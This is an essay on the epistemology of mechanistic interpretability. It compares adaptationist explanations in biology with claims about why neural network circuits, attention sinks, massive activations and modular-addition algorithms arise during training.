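Archaeologists use good design as evidence of purpose, and it sometimes misleads them. Certain Babylonian vessels contain iron and copper and would work as batteries, which suggests that they were batteries. On another view, they held sacred scrolls, and their makers believed that the metals protected the scrolls from divine terror. If so, reasoning about electricity could not have revealed why the metals are there.

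Dennett holds that an inventor is just another user. Even if Turing and von Neumann had disowned the use of their machine as a word processor, it would still be a marvellous one. He even says that ignoring the record of an artifact's research and development gives us better grounds for reliable claims about its function. This is reasonable advice for predicting what a thing will be useful for. But how well the vessels would work as batteries doesn't settle why they contain iron and copper.

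A circuit has no designer whose beliefs could settle what it is for, but its checkpoints and training text record how it developed. That record can be surprising. When Chen and colleagues traced the training text that most influenced induction heads, they found that it included XML and a repeated nonsense string. Few people would have guessed this by reasoning from good design, which might instead suggest that induction heads exist because names recur in stories. Ignoring the record, as Dennett advises, would mean discarding the best evidence about why the circuit exists.

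### Many explanations of one network

Even the decomposition may not be unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first listed every part of the network that could compute XOR on its own, and found 85. They then looked for ways of interpreting each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. There were about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 altogether. A simple invented neuron, whose output is the sum of inputs A and B, shows how this can happen:

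| A | B | Neuron's output | "On" if above 0.5 | "On" if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes "A or B" with the lower threshold and "A and B" with the higher one. Both gates are useful steps towards XOR, so a researcher could plausibly attribute either purpose to the neuron.

Working in the other direction, Méloux and colleagues started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. They counted a match only if changing the network's internal values altered its output exactly as the same change would in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

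The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the decline levelled off after four gates. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers.

These networks are tiny compared with GPT-2, and a language model that must do thousands of things with the same weights may allow fewer rival interpretations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the difference in scale, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to demonstrate it. Rival explanations have also appeared in published research. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two studies that gave apparently valid explanations of the same model but proposed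 mutually inconsistent mechanisms. The 76.9 percent figure for head 10.7 shows that one account fits well, but doesn't rule out an incompatible account that fits equally well.

### Choosing between explanations

One reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss themselves, is that an explanation needs only to predict a network's behaviour or help people control it. Several incompatible explanations might do that. This is a good answer for someone who takes the design stance to make predictions. It helps less with the claim that training built a part because it reduced loss, since the cause doesn't depend on which description of the part is convenient.

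Another reply is to set stricter criteria for explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose four in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation must be about the network itself rather than the software system around it, refer to real entities inside the network, trace an unbroken chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the right outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation to match what happens at each layer. This resembles Fodor's distinction between weak and strong equivalence.

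The stricter standard would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, which qualified only because they gave the right outputs when run alone. Whether it would eliminate the 159 matches is less clear, because they had already passed tests on the network's internal values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network still has a single true explanation, and that an account which predicts the activity at every layer is probably close to it, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. This argument is weakest in the situation Méloux and colleagues found, where many incompatible accounts succeed, because most of those accounts must be succeeding without being true.

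The remaining option is to rank the explanations that pass. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to simplicity, to fruitfulness (success beyond the problem that the explanation was made for) and to being hard to vary. For an explanation E, they define

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this quantity, so that no small change to E would improve it. But a function can have many local maxima, so two very different explanations could both be hard to vary.

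These standards favour copy suppression over the original hypothesis, hedging. Copy suppression specifies which token the head will lower and when, whereas hedging is compatible with a head that lowers any confident prediction. Copy suppression also helps explain how the model compensates for ablated heads. When researchers ablate the three heads that copy "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they reduce Mary's score by less. McDougall and colleagues found that this accounts for 39 percent of the compensation.

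Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish mechanistic explanations from explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", because explanations by purpose don't supply a continuous chain of causes. By their criteria, an account of how head 10.7 detects and suppresses a copied token can qualify as mechanistic. The claim that the head exists because it stops naive copying would qualify only if it came with its own causal chain, running through the training updates that built the head.

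## Just-so stories, by-products and leftovers

McDougall and colleagues replaced one proposed purpose for GPT-2's negative heads, hedging, with a more specific one, copy suppression, and their tests suggest this was progress. But biologists have argued for decades about explanations that develop this way, because someone who responds to every failed explanation by looking for another purpose will never find out that a structure has none.

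### The charge against adaptationism

Adaptationists are biologists who explain most traits as designs that natural selection favoured for some use. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) say that adaptationists usually divide an organism into traits and give each one a purpose. If a trait serves its purpose badly, adaptationists call it a compromise with the needs of other traits, so even a poor design counts as part of the best possible whole. Gould and Lewontin compare this reasoning to that of Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who thinks that noses exist to carry spectacles.

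Biologists can make a mistake just by dividing an organism into traits, before they explain any of them. The human chin looks like a trait, but it results from the interaction of two growing regions of the jaw, so it may be the wrong unit to pick when asking what something is for.

The spandrels are in St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on round arches and four tapering triangular spaces remain between them. Mosaics fill the spaces so well that one might think the spaces exist for the mosaics. But anyone who puts a dome on arches gets the spaces, whether or not an artist uses them. Biologists now use "spandrel" for any by-product. (Dennett objected in 1995, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, that the builders had other options and chose these surfaces largely for their looks. Calling something a by-product is also a claim about its origin, and it needs evidence too.)

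Gould and Lewontin's best example of an untested story comes from David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning male attacked the dummy and, less often, his own mate. He attacked the dummy less each time after that and almost stopped attacking his mate. Barash reasoned that a rival threatens a male's paternity only before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggest that the male had recognised the same dummy. Showing a male the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid would have separated the two explanations.

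Other researchers repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, and the males never attacked their mates. The researchers conjectured that replacement females are scarce in that species, so a male that drove his mate away would risk not finding another. Researchers had now proposed a purpose for both the attacks and their absence.

Amundson points out in *Two Concepts of Constraint* that Gould and Lewontin do not say such hypotheses are impossible to refute. Biologists often refute them, but each time they still believe that the trait is an adaptation to something.

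### Dennett's reply

Dennett defends the assumption of good design as a way of deciding what to investigate. In his example of a bird that lays four eggs, the biologist learns very little if every calculation gives four as the best number. The biologist learns more from a false prediction, because it suggests that they have misunderstood the problem the bird faces.

*Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) distinguishes this sort of research policy from the claim that most traits are adaptations. The policy could be worth following even if the claim were false, as long as biologists sometimes concluded that a trait has no function.

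The bluebirds show how hard that is to guarantee. The second team found a false prediction and, as Dennett recommends, asked what the first account had left out. Their answer, a scarcity of females, would have been a good one if they had gone on to count the females. Dennett's policy therefore works only if each repair leads to a new test, and if that test could support the explanation "it has no purpose".

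Dennett also argues that sceptics cannot easily hold a middle position, because anyone who says that eyes are for seeing has already accepted that natural selection can favour a feature for what it does. That seems right, but Gould and Lewontin can accept it, because they are asking how a biologist would recognise the features that selection did not favour.

### Explaining a form without a purpose

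The philosopher of biology Ron Amundson criticised Dennett's 1983 defence of adaptationism in *Doctor Dennett and Doctor Pangloss* (1990), and Dennett replied in the same journal with *Dr. Pangloss knows best* (1990). In a 1994 paper, Amundson argues that adaptationists misunderstand what developmental biologists mean by "constraint".

Adaptationists use "constraint" to mean something that stops an organism from being as well adapted as it could be. They find constraints by working out the best design and seeing where the organism falls short of it. Developmental biologists use the word to mean a limit on the forms an embryo can grow into, whether or not another form would be better. They can find such limits by studying growth, without working out the best design.

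Amundson's example is the spiral of leaves around a stem. In many plants, the turn from one leaf to the next is a fraction of a circle made from neighbouring Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before). With a fraction of 3/5, each leaf sits 216 degrees round from the last and directly above the leaf five places before it. The mathematician Chauncey Wright noticed that, as the Fibonacci numbers get larger, these fractions approach an angle at which no leaf would exactly shade another, and he concluded that the pattern exists to catch light. But fractions made from small numbers, such as 3/5, produce overlaps and are far more common than those made from large numbers, and infinitely many other angles would prevent exact overlap just as well.

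G. J. Mitchison explained the pattern by the way stems grow. If existing leaves and the growing tip give off a substance that inhibits new leaves, and the next leaf forms at the first place where the substance is weak enough, Fibonacci spirals follow mathematically. K. J. Niklas then found in simulations that the patterns differ in how much light they catch, but that plants can make up the difference by tilting their leaves or spacing them further apart. Growth therefore limits the plant's form, but this need not put the plant at a disadvantage, so a biologist who looked for constraints only where a design fell short would have missed the limit.

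In his 1990 paper on interpretation, Dennett's general answer to critics who cite developmental constraints is that they are "talking past the opposition". He says adaptationists know that evolution doesn't produce perfect designs, and assume good design only because interpretation is impossible without that assumption. This answers people who think adaptationists have overlooked imperfection, but not Amundson, because Mitchison explained the spirals without interpreting them as a design.

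Critics of adaptationism still have to supply explanations of this kind. Brigandt, in *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*, notes that biologists in the 1980s widely used constraint to criticise neo-Darwinism, but that criticism alone doesn't provide an alternative. People who study neural networks are better placed to supply them, because they can inspect and change the counterparts of development, which are the architecture, the random starting weights and the training method.

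### Interpretability creationism

Naomi Saphra made a similar charge against her own field in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Her title refers to methods that examine only the finished network and ignore how it developed. She opens with the old European belief that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured to have a guest. It was hard to see that the bird was being tricked before anyone asked how cuckoos had evolved.

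Saphra nearly made the same mistake. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times from different random seeds, and the classifiers fell into clusters that handled new cases differently. They suspected that training runs were getting trapped in separate regions. But the runs in one cluster might just have been slower, and would have joined the other cluster with more training. The finished models alone could not rule this out. Checkpoints from during training showed that the models most central to a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

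She concedes that researchers can support some claims by analysing only the finished network, such as that a neuron responds to some property or that the network still holds some piece of information. She compares such claims to what ancient people knew about organs: "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, so the last example also shows that a purpose can seem obvious and be wrong. She also thinks that watching training is not always enough, because causal claims require interventions. She proposes only that anyone who analyses a trained network repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints.

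The concession applies to claims about a circuit's current benefit. Saying that a circuit exists because it reduced loss is a stronger claim, and ablating the finished network can't rule out other explanations.

### Four alternatives to a current reason

Saphra borrows several of these rivals from biology. The human tailbone has lost its original function, a complex eye could not develop before light-sensitive cells, and much of our DNA has no effect on our bodies. Chance, which Gould and Lewontin discuss at length, is another. Each predicts something different about a network:

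| Alternative | Why the structure exists | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | It comes with something else, such as another circuit or the training method | Changing that other thing removes the structure, and the loss is no worse |
| Leftover | It once lowered the loss and no longer does | Ablation does harm at an early checkpoint but not at the end |
| Stepping stone | It made a later structure learnable | Suppressing it early prevents or delays the later structure, but removing it afterwards does little harm |
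| Chance | The starting weights or the order of the text happened to favour it | Runs that differ only in their random seeds often lack it, and do equally well |

A leftover can also have been a stepping stone to another circuit. Induction heads may have been stepping stones too, though they remain useful themselves. Weight decay makes leftovers harder to explain. At the settings used earlier, a weight with no effect on the loss halves in about 7,000 steps, so a leftover should fade unless training stops first. A part may look like a leftover only because backup heads take over its work when researchers ablate it.

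Chance matters less in gradient descent than in natural selection, where most improvements are lost by accident. A new mutation with a 1 percent advantage has only about a 2 percent probability of spreading through a population. But chance can still decide between equally good solutions. Gould and Lewontin describe land snails on windy coasts that have evolved thick, squat, white shells through twelve different combinations of developmental pathways. The wind explains why the shells are thick and squat, but there may be no reason why neighboring islands have different combinations. Similarly, repetition in the text may explain why a network has an induction head, while the starting weights explain why it is the third head in the fifth layer.

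A by-product can become useful, as the spandrels did when artists put mosaics in them. So a structure that lowers the loss may still have begun as a by-product.

### Large values on particular coordinates

The residual stream, the vector that a transformer keeps for each token, provides a fairly clear case of a by-product. In large language models, a few coordinates of this vector take enormous values. This is surprising because heads and MLPs read the vector through weight matrices, so one could rotate all the vectors, apply the opposite rotation to the matrices, and get the same predictions. Individual coordinates should therefore be no more special than any other direction.

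Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, considered three possible causes of these coordinates, all parts of the system that treat coordinates separately: the layers that rescale the vector, the rounding of numbers in the computer, and Adam, the version of gradient descent that most language models use. They ruled out the first two and provisionally concluded that Adam was the cause. Someone looking for a purpose might instead suppose that the network reserves these coordinates for important information.

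Adam's behaviour depends on which axes the programmer happened to use. It divides each weight's recent average slope by the typical size of that weight's slopes. On the first step the two are equal in size, so every weight with a nonzero slope moves by the full step size η, however steep the slope is. If the gradient is (1, 0), plain gradient descent and Adam both take a step of (−η, 0). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71). Plain gradient descent still takes the same step, now written as (−0.71η, −0.71η), but Adam's step becomes (−η, −η), which is 1.41 times as long.

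In the most telling experiment, the researchers trained a transformer that used one set of axes for the residual stream and another for the computation inside each layer. The extreme values appeared inside the layers but not in the residual stream. They also found that transformers don't need special coordinates to train and work properly. Together, these results come close to identifying the extreme values as a by-product.

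In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul and colleagues (2024) supported the diagnosis by changing the optimiser. Their version rotates the gradients at random, applies Adam, and rotates the result back. They measured extreme values by kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and would be about 1,000 if one coordinate in a thousand held nearly all the magnitude. Together with a change to attention, the new optimiser reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1.

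Ablation alone would have suggested the opposite conclusion. Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that setting a few of the largest values to zero ruins a model's predictions, while fixing them at their averages does almost no harm, so the network relies on them as constants. Adam explains why the large values lie along single coordinates, but there may still be a reason for the network to have a large constant value in some direction.

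### Neurons with several jobs

Researchers have long reported polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so features share neurons.

Suppose two features, a and b, are each present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), independently of each other, and a network has to reproduce both from one stored number. It can store a − b, reading a positive number as a and a negative number as b. This works unless both are present. They then cancel and the network misses both, so the average squared error is 2p². Or it can store only a and always guess the average for b, with an error of p(1 − p). Sharing the number gives the lower error when p is below 1/3.

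| Probability of each feature | Error when sharing | Error when storing only a |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below one third. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that training produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers. When the features were always present, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the networks stored all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon. On this account, the free-floating rationale for a shared neuron is that rare features seldom interfere with each other.

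Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that features can share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. In their small networks, a penalty on activity pushed each feature to settle on a single neuron, usually the one the random starting weights slightly favoured. With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair favours the same neuron with probability 1/m. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that gives 4,950/1,000, or about five pairs. Training leaves a pair together if its features push the neuron in opposite directions, because they then interfere very little, so about half the pairs should survive.

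The two accounts differ about what happens in wider networks. If sharing exists only to save space, it should disappear once there is a neuron for every feature. If it is an accident, doubling the neurons only halves the number of shared ones, and eliminating them would take a number of neurons roughly equal to the square of the number of features. Lecomte and colleagues present accident as a second cause that can operate alongside the need to save space. Their networks show that such accidents are possible, but not how many of a language model's shared neurons arose this way.

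In late 2026 it became less clear how much there was to explain. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most individual neurons are understandable. He estimated that about 90 percent of neurons in one open language model have a single main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

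Neither result completely rules out sharing. The neuron that stores a − b has one job when its value is positive and another when it is negative, so Cammarata's measure would count it as clean. A neuron that never contributes two concepts at once might also contribute different ones on different texts, as the space-saving account would predict for rare features. But if most neurons have one main job, both theories explain something much less common than their proponents thought.

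Gould and Lewontin tell a story about this kind of error. The philosopher Herbert Spencer told Francis Galton that fingerprint ridges protect the delicate openings of the sweat glands, which he thought lay in the valleys between the ridges. Galton replied that the argument was beautiful and deserved to be true, but that the openings are on top of the ridges.

### Attention to the first token

Many attention heads in language models direct most of their attention to the first token of the text, even when it is only a marker that carries no information about the content. Researchers call this an attention sink. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token received more attention than any other in 98 percent of the heads in popular models such as Llama.

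The softmax formula provides part of the explanation. A head gives each earlier position j a score s_j and turns the scores into weights:

weight of j = e^(s_j) / (the sum of e^(s_k) over all positions k).

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. If none of 1,000 tokens is relevant and the head scores them all at zero, it still adds their average to the current vector. But if it raises the first token's score to 9.1, that token gets 90 percent of the weight. If the head copies almost nothing from the first token, its output shrinks to about a tenth of what it was.

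*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero et al., 2025) argues that networks need such a brake because every layer mixes information between positions. In a much simplified case, each layer replaces 25 percent of a later position's vector with the vector of an earlier position. After ten layers, 6 percent of the original difference between the two vectors is left. If a sink reduces the replaced share to 2.5 percent, 78 percent is left.

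Their evidence fits this account. In Google's Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a prompt and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread further when they left out the marker that normally comes first. Gemma had always seen that marker in training, so some of the extra spread may come from the prompt being unfamiliar. They also trained small models on passages of different lengths. Models trained on longer passages, which offer more to mix, developed stronger sinks, and those trained on very short passages had almost none. Sinks were also more common in bigger models. About 46 percent of heads had a strong sink in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, compared with about 78 percent in the 405-billion-weight version.

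Other experiments make sinks look like a side effect of softmax. Gu and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, replaced softmax with a formula that computes each attention weight separately, so the weights don't have to add up to 1. No sinks appeared in models with up to a billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept softmax but multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token. They compared 30 variants in models with up to 15 billion parameters. The best gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent and improved the models' predictions.

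These results don't refute the idea of a brake, and Gu is an author of both the 2024 paper and the one by Barbero and colleagues. Each change removed the sink but supplied another way to silence a head, either a gate near zero or a formula that lets all the weights be small. To show that the brake is unnecessary, someone would have to train a network with no sinks and no other means of silencing a head, and find that it performs as well.

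The most defensible claim is therefore that if a network uses softmax attention, sinks exist because they lower the loss on text where a head's output wouldn't be useful. This benefit explains why the network has a way to suppress the head's output, and softmax explains why the suppression takes the odd form of attending to the first token. In the case of leaves, Wright mistakenly expected the benefit to explain the form as well.

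### Dead salmon

In all three disputes, researchers at least agreed on how to detect the pattern they were arguing about, but some interpretability methods find patterns where there are none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, which ran many tests without correcting for their number, found places in the salmon's brain where activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, a thousand independent tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

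*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so no part of it exists because it reduced loss. Yet researchers have found plausible explanations in random networks with most of the main methods, including circuit discovery. Méloux and colleagues also fed 300 film reviews to a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an older Google language model. Several patterns in its activity correlated with whether a review was favourable. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, could also predict this better than chance.

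The probe isn't wrong, since even random weights pass on some information about which words a review contains. The mistake is to credit the network with having learned to represent sentiment. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing each finding with what the same method finds in randomised copies of the network. If k out of B random copies do at least as well as the trained network, the estimated p-value is

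p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

They tried this on BERT with 20 random copies. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained network easily beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were. The test was strict, because with 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8 percent, and a single random copy that matched the trained network would raise it to 9.5 percent. The later layers showed a growing advantage on sentiment, so more copies might have changed the result.

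Méloux and colleagues consider this comparison a very weak test. A statistical correction solves the salmon's problem, but several incompatible explanations can fit a neural network equally well, as in the XOR networks Méloux studied earlier. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions it should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure error, then report the full range of explanations that fit the evidence.

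Comparing a trained network with a random one is a good way to tell whether training produced a structure, but it can't show why. The large coordinates in the residual stream appear only with training, so this comparison would easily show that training produced them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah had to compare trained networks with each other to trace the coordinates to the Adam optimizer.

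## Claims that the task made the structure inevitable

Large values on particular coordinates appear in many language models and are probably a by-product of Adam, so a structure can be widespread without being useful. Neuroscientists nevertheless use agreement between separately trained systems to argue that a structure is so useful for a task that any network trained well enough on that task would develop it. If that is true of a circuit, the circuit exists because training had no good alternative to it.

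### The argument from neuroscience

In *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains* (2023), Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs observe that neuroscientists increasingly know how brains perform tasks but less often ask why brains work the way they do. They suggest asking when networks optimised for a task resemble people performing it. If training on the task alone gives a network some property of the brain, the task may explain why the brain has that property.

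Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, apply this reasoning to the brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. Networks trained only to name the objects in photographs predicted the activity of neurons in these areas, even though they were trained on no brain data. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers that corresponded to the wrong brain area predicted this activity less well. Cao and Yamins conclude that the neurons respond as they do because the task requires it, since otherwise the match would be a very unlikely coincidence.

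The claim that a task made a structure inevitable works only if the task has few good solutions. Cao and Yamins's "contravariance principle" is that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and so the more alike any two solutions will be. For example, far fewer networks could recognise a thousand kinds of object than could tell a black image from a white one.

The argument also assumes that evolution shaped the brain for roughly the task researchers trained the network on. Cao and Yamins call their approach "methodological adaptationism" and accept that it can fail. If a task has several very different solutions, and evolution happened to reach one of them, the task doesn't explain why the brain has that one rather than another.

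A shared architecture can also produce some of the resemblance. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) note that networks with random weights often predict brain activity substantially better than chance, though usually less well than trained ones.

### Turning the principle into theorems

Yamins and Nayebi prove two versions of the principle. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map, plus a constant, turns one network's activity into the other's. The networks are strongly aligned if their individual neurons match, apart from scaling. They define the difficulty of the task as m, the smallest number of neurons whose nonlinear responses a layer must use to reach a given loss.

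The first theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, at least m of the d neurons in the earlier layer must match individually, where m is the number the task needs. If a layer has 100 neurons and the task needs 80 of them, at least 80 must match. The proof relies on the kink in a neuron's response where the neuron switches on. A linear map can't remove that kink, so the two networks must have their kinks in the same places.

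The second theorem is closer to a claim of inevitability. If two networks are "minimal", which roughly means that no layer contains redundant neurons, alignment at the last layer implies alignment at the earlier ones. The exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

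The theorems do not establish whether real networks and brains are minimal, or whether training might favour the exceptional weights. The second theorem also applies only to networks whose final layers already agree up to a linear map, which is a stronger condition than giving the same answers, as a much simpler task shows.

### Addition on a circle

Adding two numbers modulo p means dividing their sum by p and keeping the remainder. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this for p = 113, using 30 percent of all possible pairs. They found that the transformer placed the numbers around a circle and added them as angles.

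For p = 5, each number is worth 72 degrees. To compute 3 + 4, the network starts with the cosines and sines of 216 and 288 degrees:

- cos 216° = −0.81 and sin 216° = −0.59
- cos 288° = 0.31 and sin 288° = −0.95

It then multiplies and combines them to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

- cos(total) = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81
- sin(total) = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59

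These correspond to 144 degrees, the position of 2, which is the right answer. The network scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between the total and c. It can repeat this at another frequency k, where each unit is worth 72k degrees.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score at k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
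| Average | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1.00 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Each frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but the scores for wrong answers vary between frequencies, so combining them makes the right answer stand out. The network for p = 113 relied on five frequencies. Removing those five reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

The network first memorised the training pairs, which made its training loss very low, but it failed on new pairs. It gradually built the circular method, and weight decay then removed the memorised answers. Without some such pressure towards smaller weights, the sudden improvement on new pairs did not occur. Memorisation and the circular method both reduce training loss, so an explanation of why the circuit exists has to include the pressure on the weights.

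### What the margin proof shows

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) made this reason precise for a simpler network. For one pair of numbers, the margin is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. A network's margin is the smallest of these over all pairs, with the total size of the weights held fixed. Maximising it makes the right answer's lead on the hardest pair as large as possible.

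They proved that in any network of their type with the maximum margin, each active neuron uses one frequency and every frequency has at least one neuron.

The first property arises because a neuron's average contribution at each frequency is the product of three strengths, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. If a neuron puts all its weight into one frequency, with all three strengths equal to x, it contributes in proportion to x³. If it splits its weight evenly between two frequencies, each strength falls to x/√2 and the total is 2(x/√2)³ ≈ 0.71x³, which is 29 percent less.

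The table for p = 5 shows why the network as a whole should still use every frequency. With k = 1 alone, the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one is 1.00 − 0.31 = 0.69. If half the neurons use each frequency, the scores are the averages in the last row, and the gap is 1.25. Both arrangements have the same weight under the measure used in the proof.

Morwani and colleagues also describe a network that gives the right answers without any of this structure, a lookup table with two neurons for every pair of numbers. With its weights balanced as well as possible, its margin for p = 71 is about a sixth of the maximum. A network can therefore answer correctly without using sines and cosines, but it must use them to reach the largest margin.

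This is a proof of optimality, but it depends on many conditions. The network has one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons, each neuron squares its input, and the training data include every pair. The proof also relies on an unusual measure of total weight.

The theorem describes the best network, not how training proceeds. Morwani and colleagues use an earlier result that, as the penalty on weights shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest penalised loss approach the maximum margin. Gradient descent might still fail to find those networks. In their experiments it came close, and almost every neuron ended up with a single frequency. When they used ordinary ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty, which the proof doesn't cover, a typical neuron had about 90 percent of its strength at one frequency.

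The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied fits the theorem only partly. It used five of the 56 distinct frequencies available when p = 113. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the transformer's architecture and penalty differed from the theorem's and it was trained on less than a third of the data. But the proof better explains why sines and cosines are good features than why that transformer learned its particular circuit.

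A complete explanation would also describe how the features form. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) called a precise theory of how they emerge an open problem, and addressed it for a small network of squaring neurons, which learns the frequencies one at a time during training.

### The clock and the pizza

Even networks that place numbers on a circle can add them in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the method just described, the "clock". Others used the "pizza" method, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and works out which line through the centre it lies on.

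In the example with p = 5, the sums 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all have the answer 2. The midpoints of these three pairs lie on one line through the centre, but at different distances from the centre.

| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 (distance from centre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 72° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 + 4 | 252° | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 72° | 1.00 | 0.31 |

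The pizza method separates the correct answer from the others least clearly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. In a network with constant attention, they isolated one circle at a time and compared the network's scores with each method's formula. The pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation, and the clock formula for 75 percent.

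Whether a network learned the clock or the pizza depended largely on its architecture. The clock has to multiply numbers, which attention can do, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons. As Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention, networks switched sharply from the pizza to the clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

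Many networks used neither method in a clean form. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on unseen pairs arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The threshold for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have had imperfect circles, but Zhong and colleagues also found lines and three-dimensional curves. They conclude that discovering a familiar algorithm is "not inevitable", even on this task.

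The second theorem of Yamins and Nayebi doesn't apply to the clock and the pizza, although both give the right answers, because no linear map can turn the clock's output into the pizza's. The clock's scores are the same for 3 + 4 and 0 + 2, so any fixed map of those scores must give the same result for both sums, but the pizza's scores for the two sums differ.

### How much do separate runs agree?

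Later researchers found that the methods had more in common when described more abstractly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to the theorem, for example, a whole number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders when divided by 3 and by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth one, and the groups together single out one answer.

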